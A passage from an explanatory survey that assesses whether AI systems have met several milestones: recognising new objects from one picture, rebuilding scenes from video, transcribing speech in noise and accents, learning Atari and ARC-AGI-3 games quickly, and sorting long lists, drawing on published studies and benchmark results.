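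*Finding NeMO* (2026) describes a network that can detect an unfamiliar object in a scene and estimate which way it is facing, using only a set of views of that object. The network is trained once, on a synthetic dataset built from about 11,000 objects, and needs no further training for new ones.

Both systems get more information than the milestone allows, since a video or a set of views shows several sides of the object. This is sensible engineering, because walking round an object with a camera takes a few seconds, but it makes practical work on new objects weaker evidence about recognition from a single picture than its titles may suggest.

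### Odd angles and new backgrounds

People are good at recognising familiar objects in unusual positions, and for years image networks were not. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested both on computer-generated objects from 51 ImageNet classes, some upright and some rotated. Both chose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

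Upright objects were easy for both people and models. On rotated ones, people scored 98.9% with unlimited viewing time, and the best of five networks trained only for vision scored 70.1%. Most vision-language models also did much worse on rotated objects. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, which scored 97.7%. There were only 96 rotated images, so it trailed people by about one image.

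The image selection was somewhat unfair to machines, because another network, EfficientNet, had already got 45 of the rotated images wrong. On the other rotated images, people still scored nearly 100%, while the best vision-only network scored 82%. When people saw an image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need extra mental processing to recognise objects from odd angles.

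By 2024 at least one model could recognise familiar objects from odd angles about as well as people, which removes one reason to think that machines must fall short of the milestone. This result doesn't show that a model could do so after one picture, since all of the objects belong to classes with many examples in ImageNet. The objects also had no background, so the test left out the clutter of a real scene.

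### People and machines after one picture

Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made a direct comparison on new objects in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*. They generated unfamiliar 3D objects and asked people to tell them apart in pairs. Each image appeared for about a fifth of a second, with the object at a random angle, size and position on a random background. The person pressed one of two keys and learned whether the answer was right.

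After a single image, people averaged only 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They reached 75% after about four images and 87% after 99. For the hardest tenth of the pairs, accuracy averaged only about 65% over the whole session. Performing "as well as a typical human" is therefore a fairly low standard for some objects, at least when people see them only briefly.

Lee and DiCarlo compared people with 2,408 simple learning systems. Each system took embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet and learned a dividing line between two objects, adjusting it after every answer. Many matched or beat the average person by the end of the session, but all did worse than the average person over the first five images.

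A second experiment tested learning from single pictures more carefully. People learned two objects from one image of each and then saw altered versions. They recognised the objects almost perfectly when the object moved, the background or contrast changed, or the object turned like the hands of a clock. They did worse when it turned to show a different side, changed size or became blurred. When images had missing pixels, blur, noise or changes of size, the best learning systems all did worse than people.

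People were therefore ahead in this comparison. But the networks had trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs, far fewer images than current networks train on, and Lee and DiCarlo kept the learning rules simple because they were studying how the brain might work. Networks such as DINOv2 and the vision-language models of 2026 are much stronger, so the gap in 2023 is weak evidence that people are still ahead.

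### Is the human-level clause met?

None of these studies tested a current model and people on the same new objects, in real scenes, after one photograph, so the verdict has to rest on results that each cover only part of the task. Wang and colleagues used one picture, but only five candidates and no human participants. Mathioulakis and colleagues had 100 candidates, but 24 views of each object. Ollikka and colleagues compared a strong model with people, but on familiar classes.

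The word "new" is essential to the survey's question. A current model would very probably recognise the survey's own example, a platypus, without being shown a picture first, so anyone who took that example at face value and ignored the word "new" could call the milestone met.

The published results don't establish human-level recognition of objects that really are new. An accuracy of 74% to 85% with five candidates looks low, although people might also find unfamiliar Lego bricks or hieroglyphs difficult. What a leading lab could build within a year matters more. Mathioulakis and colleagues raised DINOv2's accuracy by almost 15 percentage points using images of 6,000 objects and a consumer graphics card. A leading lab could use millions of objects, realistic backgrounds and a much larger model, and could add a detector to find the object first. Such a system seems more likely than not to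 match a typical person by now, but this is a judgement about what someone could build, and a good test could overturn it. The 2023 verdict that the milestone was unmet is easier to defend, because there was much weaker evidence then that AI could do this.

To settle the question, a test would need objects newer than the model's training data, as with grouping. Newly described species would work for natural kinds, as long as they don't look too much like known ones. The organisers would give people and machines the same single photograph of each object, then show both the same new photographs from homes, streets and countryside and ask whether the object was in each one. Half of the new photographs would show the object at various angles and sizes, sometimes partly hidden. The other half would show something similar instead, so that answering "yes" every time would score only 50%.

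People should be able to look for as long as they like, since the survey's question sets no time limit. The "typical human" would be the median participant, without special training.

A test with more photographs also measures accuracy more precisely. If a system's true accuracy is 90%, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points with 100 independent photographs and about ±2 with 1,000. Ten photographs of one object are not independent, because an awkward shape makes all of them hard. Testing 100 objects with ten photographs each would therefore be much more informative than testing ten objects with 100 photographs each.

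## Can machines rebuild a scene from video and follow speech in noise?

Both tasks are difficult because some of the evidence is missing. A short video leaves out parts of a room, and noise covers parts of a sentence. Neither task involves new classes of things, so it matters less whether the training data included a particular animal, such as a platypus.

The new-viewpoint milestone requires a machine to produce, from a video, a 3D model and a "realistic video of the same scene" from a very different angle. Grace and colleagues give the example of using a video of one path through a house to create a video of another. The speech milestone requires a machine to match a typical person at following speech in varied accents in "a noisy environment".

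### Finding the camera

No single frame of a video records how far away things are, but movement gives clues. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. If the camera moves a distance B and its focal length is f pixels, an object at depth Z shifts by

shift = f × B / Z.

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 cm sideways, a lamp 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels in the image and a wall 5 metres away shifts by 20.

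An ordinary video doesn't include the camera's movements either, so the program has to work out the movement and the depths together. The classical method is structure from motion. The program finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a picture frame, and matches them across frames. It then looks for the camera poses (positions and directions) and the 3D points that minimise

E = Σ |xᵢⱼ − π(Pᵢ, Xⱼ)|².

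Here xᵢⱼ is where point j appears in frame i, Pᵢ is the camera's estimated pose, and Xⱼ is the point's estimated position in space. The function π calculates where the point should appear if both estimates are right.

The rebuilt scene has no absolute size, because a doll's house filmed with a tiny camera movement can produce the same video as a real house filmed with a large one. That doesn't matter for the milestone, since the new video would look the same at either size. Blank walls and blurred frames are more serious problems because they have few points to match.

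### Neural radiance fields

The matched points form a cloud far too sparse to make a realistic picture. In 2020, Ben Mildenhall and colleagues introduced neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which describe all of the space in a scene. A NeRF is a network trained on a single scene. Given a position and a viewing direction, it outputs a colour, c, and a density, σ, which measures how strongly that spot blocks light.

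To calculate a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it:

C = ∫ T(t) σ(t) c(t) dt, where T(t) = exp(−∫ σ(s) ds).

The distance along the ray is t, and the second integral runs from the camera to t. T(t) is the share of the light from that distance that gets through to the camera. In practice, the program takes a series of points along the ray and replaces the integral with a sum:

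C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, where αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ).

δᵢ is the gap between neighbouring points, αᵢ is the share of light blocked in that gap, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray passes through steam that blocks 10% of the light, then a curtain that blocks 80% of what is left, and ends at a solid wall. The pixel's colour is 10% steam, 72% curtain and 18% wall.

Training compares these calculated pixels with the real frames and adjusts the network to reduce the differences. Nobody has to supply a 3D model. Once the calculated frames match the video, the program can render views from camera positions that aren't in the video. The first NeRFs needed a day or more of training for each scene and were slow to produce pictures because every pixel required many runs of the network.

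### Gaussian splatting

Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues removed most of this delay in 2023 with Gaussian splatting. Their method represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, often millions of them, instead of a network. The opacity of each blob falls with distance from its centre, μ:

α(x) = o × exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here o is the opacity at the centre, and the matrix Q sets the blob's size, shape and orientation. The program projects the blobs onto the picture, sorts them from front to back, and blends their colours with the same sum that a NeRF uses. It skips empty space, so an ordinary graphics processor can render video in real time.

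Training usually starts with one blob at each point found by structure from motion. The program then moves, stretches, splits and deletes blobs until their rendered images match the video frames. If the camera poses are wrong, the blobs can't match every frame at once, and the scene comes out blurred or doubled.

### Reconstruction in a single pass

NeRFs and Gaussian splatting both start from scratch with each new scene. *Geometry-Guided 3D Visual Token Pruning for Video-Language Models* (2026) contrasts this computationally intensive approach with feed-forward reconstruction, in which a network trained on many scenes estimates the geometry of a new one in a single pass.

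DUSt3R, an early example, takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel in both. According to *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025), it needs no information about the camera or its position. A later network, VGGT, handles many frames at once and predicts camera poses as well as depths. Its layers alternate between relating the parts of one frame to each other and relating all the frames to each other, according to *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025). This replaces explicit point matching.

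Networks from 2025 and 2026 have removed several restrictions. *VG3R* (2026) lists some that handle moving scenes and one, MapAnything, that also predicts absolute size. *FFVO* (2026) describes systems that reconstruct routes of several kilometres by dividing them into sections and aligning the results, so a house should be well within their range.

Feed-forward networks can handle some scenes where structure from motion fails, because they have learned what rooms and streets usually look like. But *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the best of these networks are still significantly less accurate at finding camera poses where classical methods work well, and that earlier papers often underreported this. Even a half-degree error in camera direction moves everything in the picture by about nine pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A lab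 could reduce these errors by using the network's poses as a first guess and refining them on the scene itself.

Most of these networks also produce depths and points rather than finished pictures, so they cover only the first half of the milestone. The second half still needs a method such as Gaussian splatting to turn the geometry into video.

### Which path through the house?

If the new camera position lies between two that the video used, nearly every visible surface appeared in some frame, so the program only has to interpolate, or work out how known surfaces look from a slightly different place. If the new position is behind the sofa, the program has to show a surface that was in none of the frames. A NeRF or a set of blobs has no data for that surface and tends to produce holes, smears or floating fragments.

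The usual tests of view synthesis mostly measure interpolation. Researchers often set aside every eighth photograph of a scene, train a program on the rest, and compare its versions of the missing photographs with the originals. The neighbouring photographs normally show almost the same view, so a high score is weak evidence that the program can show the scene accurately from a substantially different angle.

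The survey's example requires a machine to both interpolate and invent. A second path through the same rooms will show many of the same walls and floors from new angles, which the machine can interpolate from the first video. It will also show surfaces the machine has to invent, such as the back of an open door, the far side of a kitchen counter and perhaps a corner that the first path missed. The machine has to invent more if the person filming walked straight down the hall, leaving out most of the house, than if they turned slowly in every room.

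A program cannot know what is on the back of a cupboard if nobody filmed it, so "realistic" must allow a plausible guess. However, "the same scene" rules out replacing the kitchen with a different one.

Video generators are good at plausible guesses because their training clips show what the far sides of things usually look like. Some accept a requested camera path and produce the frames a camera might film along it. They are weaker at consistency, so a chair may change colour or shape while it is out of view. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (2025) addresses this by using feed-forward reconstruction networks to train a generator further, so that it draws on what they have learned about 3D structure. Video generators can also help with reconstruction. *VG3R* adapts Wan2.1, a video generator, to predict depth and camera poses.

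A generated video alone doesn't meet the milestone, which requires a 3D model. One solution is to generate the missing views, then fit a single NeRF or set of blobs to the real and generated frames together. The generated back of a sofa then stays the same whenever the camera returns to it. CAT3D, a 2024 system from Google researchers, uses this approach to build 3D scenes from one or more photographs.

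Machines can therefore do the easier version of the task, which is to show new angles on surfaces the video covered, if the scene is still and the frames are sharp. The house example is harder to judge. All the necessary parts exist, and a leading lab could very probably combine them within a year, but comparing pixels with a real video of the second path would not measure success, because a believable cupboard would count as wrong if the real one was a different colour. Viewers would have to judge whether the new video looked real and whether the parts they had already seen had stayed the same.

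Mirrors and windows are still difficult because a reflection looks like another room behind the wall. People and pets are also difficult because they move between frames, and the basic methods assume a still scene.

### Counting the mistakes in a transcript

Speech is easier to score, because there is usually one correct transcript. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

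S is the number of words the transcript replaces with different ones (substitutions), D the number it leaves out (deletions), I the number it adds (insertions), and N the number of words the speaker said. If the transcript can be lined up with the speaker's words in several ways, the alignment with the fewest errors counts.

Suppose someone says "please bring the blue chairs into the garden", and the transcript reads "please bring blue chess into the old garden". The transcript leaves out the first "the", turns "chairs" into "chess" and adds "old". That makes three errors in eight spoken words, or a WER of 37.5%.

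The rate can exceed 100% because a program can add any number of words. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found that Whisper, a family of OpenAI speech recognisers, sometimes got stuck repeating itself. In the worst case, its WER was 2,161%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken.

The measure also weights all errors equally, so hearing "fifteen" as "fifty" counts the same as dropping an "um". Formatting also affects the score. When de Oliveira and colleagues counted punctuation, two older recognisers that don't produce any scored about 10 percentage points worse.

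### People and machines on the same recordings

Researchers usually describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, at +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has one tenth.

De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings at signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and +10 dB. The recordings averaged 11 seconds, and participants could pause and replay them. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

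| | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

People made almost three times as many errors in noise as Parakeet, a speech recogniser with 600 million parameters. Two features of the study favour the machines. The participants came from "diverse backgrounds", so English may not have been everyone's first language. The researchers also counted any accuracy below zero as zero, which limits the penalty when Whisper gets stuck in a loop. Neither seems likely to explain the nine-point gap, although each person transcribed only three noisy recordings.

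Whisper and Parakeet, the recognisers with the best results, base their output on the text so far as well as the audio, so they can use context to recover a word that noise has covered. The older recognisers, QuartzNet and wav2vec2, do not model how one part of the text depends on another. Whisper and Parakeet were also trained on far more varied and noisy speech.

This training seems to have made separate noise removal unnecessary. The older recognisers did better after software cleaned up the recordings, but people, Parakeet and the large Whisper models did worse, probably because the software also damages the speech when it removes noise.

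A study with native listeners gave a similar result, with one important exception. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and with the base and large versions of Whisper. They mixed sentences with either pub noise or a steady hiss with the same balance of frequencies as speech, at several speech-to-noise ratios, and some of the recorded speakers wore face masks. The listeners did better than every system except the large Whisper model, which matched them in pub noise and beat them in every other condition.

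Context alone doesn't explain Whisper's success. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the University of Zurich's account of the study, reports that the sentences had no surrounding text and that their words were hard to predict from one another. The winning model had trained on more than 500 years of speech, far more than any person hears in a lifetime, but the milestone doesn't limit how much training a model can have.

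When listeners missed part of a sentence, they tended to write down a fragment, whereas Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence with the wrong content. Whisper's errors may be worse for a reader, who can tell that a fragment is incomplete but not that a fluent sentence is wrong.

Other comparisons find a smaller gap between human and machine speech recognition. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* rates modern recognisers between normal and mildly impaired by human standards. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including telephone calls and meetings. The services that used only people were better by a fraction of a percentage point. But professionals are a tougher standard than the survey's "typical human",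 who has no training in transcription.

The evidence is weaker outside English. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, mixed 40 Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Participants could replay each sentence as often as they liked before repeating it aloud. These are the word error rates:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Sighted listeners, normal hearing | Blind listeners | Hearing-impaired listeners | Whisper | TurboScribe |
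|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 dB | 5% | 2% | 20% | 6% | 8% |
| +5 dB | 12% | 5% | 35% | 15% | 18% |
| −5 dB | 25% | 10% | 55% | 30% | 35% |
| −10 dB | 40% | 15% | 75% | 45% | 50% |

Whisper made slightly more errors than the 20 sighted listeners at every level, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sample this small can't show that the two perform equally well.

The figures are also inconsistent. Half the sentences were commands and half were questions. At −10 dB, Aldholmi reports error rates of 32% and 18% for sighted listeners on the two kinds, which average 25%, not 40%. Whisper's rates are 25% and 20%, which would put it slightly ahead of people. The study is therefore evidence that Whisper and people perform about equally well in Arabic, but it doesn't show which is better.

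### Accents and noise together

The milestone requires handling both accents and noise, but most of these studies tested only noise. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (2024) comes closest to the full task. It compared four recognisers with human listeners on English spoken in noise by second-language speakers. Only Whisper matched or exceeded human accuracy. According to Aldholmi's summary of the study, only the large version of Whisper did so, and only when the noise was fairly mild.

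*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of current voice systems, found word error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for second-language English as for native English. People also find accented speech harder, so this doesn't show that the systems fall short of the milestone.

Kim, Goldrick and Bradlow, in *Large-scale assessment of speech intelligibility*, measured how well native listeners understood 139 speakers of English, 114 of whom had learned it as a second language. Ten listeners transcribed each speaker, hearing each sentence once, at noise levels from very noisy (−4 dB) to quiet. Their average accuracy ranged from 69.9% to 94.8% for native speakers and from 43.7% to 92.7% for the others. A machine could therefore miss half the words of one of the hardest speakers and still do as well as a typical listener. Comparisons between machines and people have to use the same speaker at the same noise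 level, as the 2024 study did.

The kind of noise matters as much as its volume. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* found a four- to five-fold gap between background music, which the systems handled fairly well, and babble, the sound of other people talking. Because babble is itself speech, a recogniser can't isolate the speaker by removing everything that doesn't sound like a voice. This may also be why Whisper's advantage disappeared in Patman and Chodroff's tests with pub noise.

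### Several people talking at once

Speech recognisers still make many errors when voices overlap, especially if the microphone is some way from the speakers. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) describes a system that transcribes meetings and keeps track of who is speaking. On 20 recorded meetings, its error rate was 34.4% when it separated overlapping voices before transcribing them, 42.5% when it transcribed the mixed audio, and 55.4% when it left out the overlapping parts. These figures include words credited to the wrong person, which the milestone doesn't count as mistakes, so the error rate for the words alone could be lower.

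*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that one commercial system had a word error rate of 53.4% on passages of real meetings where people talked over each other. The system mostly followed one voice and recovered only about 18% of the second speaker's words. Combining it with another recogniser reduced the error rate to 37.9%, although the other recogniser had trained on recordings from the same collection. Overlap made up only about 3% of the meetings' audio, so a system can have a good overall score and still fail badly when people talk over each other.

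Good evidence on how people compare with machines is scarce. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that listeners could repeat a target speaker's sentence 92% of the time when voices came from different directions, while a recogniser's output was mostly unintelligible. It also gives the recogniser an error rate above 80% in heavy noise, which fits poorly with the results for Whisper and Parakeet. Only nine listeners took part, and some of the human figures came from earlier studies rather than from the same recordings. People are probably better than recognisers at following overlapping voices, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

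People in a real room can also use both ears to tell where a voice is coming from, and they can watch the speaker's lips. Someone listening to a single-channel recording through headphones can do neither. The survey doesn't specify which situation applies, and the studies in which machines outperformed people all used recordings.

By 2024, speech recognisers had met the milestone for one English speaker at a time in moderate noise. The evidence that they have met it is still good for second-language accents in mild noise and for speech in pubs, where the best system at least matched native listeners. It is much weaker for strong accents in heavy noise and for most other languages.

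A noisy dinner table would be a harder test. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the CHiME-6 collection, which contains recordings of groups of four friends talking quickly and informally while they cook and eat at home. If "a noisy environment" includes that kitchen, machines probably still hadn't met the milestone in 2026 when two friends spoke at once. A fair test would also need ordinary listeners to transcribe the same recordings, because they would miss words too.

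## Can machines cope with new games, longer lists and unfamiliar languages?

These milestones limit a machine's exposure to the new thing itself, for example to ten minutes of a game or one document in a language, but allow much more experience with other things. The table is based on the full wording that Grace and colleagues published.

| Task | What the machine may learn beforehand | What it must learn on the spot |
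|---|---|---|
| Random game | Other games | The chosen game, in under ten minutes of play |
| Atari in twenty minutes | Anything except knowledge of the particular game | The game, in twenty minutes of play |
| Long lists | How to sort shorter lists, without being given the form of the solution | Nothing new, but its method has to work on much longer lists |
| Unknown language | Not specified, but presumably other languages | The language, from one bilingual document |
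| Subtitles | Other languages, from bilingual texts and subtitled films | The language, from any number of subtitled films |

### Atari games after twenty minutes

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, became a standard test after a program called DQN learned to play dozens of them by trial and error. DQN beat professional game testers at 47% of the games, but it practised far longer than any tester. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) puts DQN's training at 200 million frames, or about 925 hours of play. That is nearly 2,800 times as long as the twenty minutes the milestone allows.

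The usual test of fast learning is Atari 100k, which covers 26 games and allows 100,000 steps of practice on each. Each step lasts four frames, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025), so the allowance is 400,000 frames, or an hour and 51 minutes at 60 frames a second. Twenty minutes of play is 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of the allowance.

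Researchers put all the games on one scale with the human-normalised score:

score = (machine − random) / (human − random).

If random button-pressing earns 200 points, a person earns 1,200, and the machine earns 900, the machine scores 70%. The human figures come from testers who had about two hours to learn each game.

By 2023, two systems, EfficientZero and BBF, had reached human level on average across the 26 games within two hours of play. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will respond and uses the predictions to plan ahead. BBF uses a larger network and trains on each stored step many times. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), BBF performs about as well after two hours of play as DQN does after 256 hours. At that time, no system had reached human level on all 26 games without far more practice.

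An average can't show whether a machine wins at half of the games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* uses the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Suppose a system scores 10%, 20%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 190%, 300% and 900% of the human score on eight games. Its interquartile mean is 100%, but it beats the human at only three of them. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also counts the games at which each system beats the human score, which is closer to what the milestone requires.

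Atari 100k scores also measure play after two hours, and a system that is good at that point may still score little better than random play after twenty minutes. However, the milestone is easier than the benchmark in two ways. The human opponents are novices rather than professional testers, and the system may have practised other games for any length of time, whereas most Atari 100k systems learn each game from scratch. A leading lab could probably meet the milestone by now with the help of such practice, but the two-hour results don't establish this.

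Testing a current language model would need some care, because a model that has read strategy guides for Atari games has game-specific knowledge, which the milestone rules out.

### Puzzles and games that nobody has seen before

The closest current test to the random game is ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

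The best entry in the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved about 54%. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles in its successor, ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while panels of experts solved every puzzle.

Large commercial models have made much more progress than competition entries, which have limited computing power. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that some of these commercial models had trained on very similar puzzles. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

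ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels are harder problems that combine what the player has learned.

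Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The Foundation uses 55 of the others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. It designed the unpublished games to be harder than the public ones and to have little in common with them, so practising on the public set should help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

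The score depends on the number of moves as well as the number of levels completed. In the form that *Schema* (2026) gives, the score for one game is

Σ l × min(1.15, (h / a)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where the sum covers the levels the machine completed. Here l is the number of the level, L is the total number of levels, a is the number of moves the machine took, and h is roughly the median number among people who finished that level. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on easy levels doesn't make up for missing the hard ones.

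Squaring the ratio penalises extra moves heavily. A machine that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A machine can therefore finish most of a game's levels and still score low. If it finishes four out of six, taking twice as many moves as a person on each, it gets 12% for the game.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Even allowing for the severe scoring, these results mean that the models finished very little.

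Some of the failure was due to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. A harness that researchers had built using three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game. On a different game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation took this as evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and it excludes such harnesses from its official scores.

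Gains from general-purpose memory are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed long histories to fit its context window. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

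OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better in September. The table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and covers the 55 games for commercial models. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's methods for retaining reasoning and condensing history.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
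|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The fair comparison with the 0.50% at launch is 62.7%, because the Standard harness treats every company's models alike. Memory also made a large difference to Astra's scores, which were at least 96.7% at every level of effort with the Provider Adapter but ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

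Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have pointed out that Astra relies on the Provider Adapter, which rival developers can't use. That is a good objection to ranking Astra against other models by its 99.9% score. The objection matters much less for the milestone, which depends on what a leading lab could build with any memory system it chooses. Human players also remember what they were thinking a few moves earlier.

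With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also took fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median for each level excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game.

Astra's notes during play suggest how it did this. It used its own shorthand to record object positions, the rules it had worked out and its next moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the guards' patrols and a check of its predictions against what happened on the screen.

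### How close is this to a random computer game?

The milestone covers a randomly selected computer game, "including difficult ones", and most computer games differ from ARC-AGI-3 in ways that affect the result:

- **Time:** an ARC-AGI-3 game waits for each move, but many ordinary games continue whether or not the player does anything. A model that reasons for several seconds before each move could master the rules of a racing game and still crash at the first bend.
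- **Predictability:** in ARC-AGI-3 the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Many ordinary games involve chance or other players.
- **Size:** the grid has 4,096 cells and the player has only a handful of controls. A modern 3D game has millions of pixels, a moving camera and perhaps dozens of controls.
- **Familiar clues:** the designers of ARC-AGI-3 left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys. An ordinary game is full of them, so a novice who sees a locked door and a key already has a good idea of what to do.

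The lack of familiar clues makes ARC-AGI-3 harder than an ordinary game, while the other three differences make it easier. The survey's milestone also allows more preparation. A machine may train on any game except the one in the test, whereas ARC Prize tries to discount any system that has trained on imitations of its games.

ARC Prize's human participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game, which is almost exactly the milestone's limit on playing time. Ten minutes is also short enough to keep the human standard low, because most novices at a complicated strategy game are still learning the menus by then.

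For turn-based puzzle games, machines had therefore met the milestone by September 2026. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13, but this doesn't affect the result because "feasible" sets no limit on price. For fast games with realistic graphics, ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence either way. A suitable test would use a random sample of newly released games, so that the model couldn't have read about them, and give ordinary people the same ten minutes as the model.

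### Why a network can sort short lists and fail on long ones

Computers have sorted lists since the 1940s, using methods that people programmed. The long-lists milestone is harder because the machine must learn from short lists a method that also works on much longer ones, an ability researchers call length generalisation.

A network is trained to give correct output on the lists in its training data. Many procedures do this when the lists are short, but only some of them can sort lists of any length. The network may learn one that fails on longer lists, and its training score won't show this.

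*Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023) shows how sharply performance can fall when lists are longer than those used in training. A transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) was trained on lists of up to 20 numbers. Increasing the training set from 1 million lists to 160 million raised accuracy on lists of 50 from 64% to nearly 90%, but accuracy on lists of 100 stayed below 1%. Larger networks didn't help at that length either.

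A longer list gives the network more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Suppose a list counts as correct only if every number is in the right place. Then 90% accuracy on lists of 50 means getting each number right about 99.8% of the time. At the same rate, the network would sort 81% of lists of 100 correctly. It sorted under 1% of them correctly, so it must have become much worse at choosing each number.

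One cause of failure on longer lists is the way many transformers represent order. They add a signal to each item that marks its position, and a network trained on lists of up to 20 items has never had to use the signal for position 21. Another cause is training on lists that vary too little in length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) found no length generalisation when all the training lists were the same length. When the lengths varied and the longest training lists had at least 35 items, networks did well at sorting lists of 50.

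In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) got transformers to add pairs of numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. The results varied widely with the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) explains what can differ between a network that sorts longer lists than it was trained on and one that fails. The researchers trained small transformers to sort whole numbers, mostly in lists of 16. All the networks sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but some failed on longer lists while others sorted them almost perfectly, even though only their random starting values differed. The researchers left out the position signals, which may be why training on a single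 length was enough for some networks to sort longer lists.

Each network had two attention layers. At every step, an attention layer gives a weight to each item in the list, and the items with the most weight have the most influence on the network's next output. To sort, the network should give the most weight to the smallest number it hasn't yet output. The networks that failed used only their first attention layer for this. That layer spread its weight over three or four nearby candidates, and later parts of the network selected one of them.

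This works while the numbers are far apart. Suppose they are drawn from 1 to 512 without repeats. In a list of 16, the chance that the next whole number after a given one is also in the list, as 42 would be for 41, is about 3%. In a list of 256 it is 50%, and in a list of 512 it is 100%. A network that has rarely had to separate close numbers therefore has to do so constantly in longer lists. The failing networks couldn't sort a run of consecutive numbers even when the list was short.

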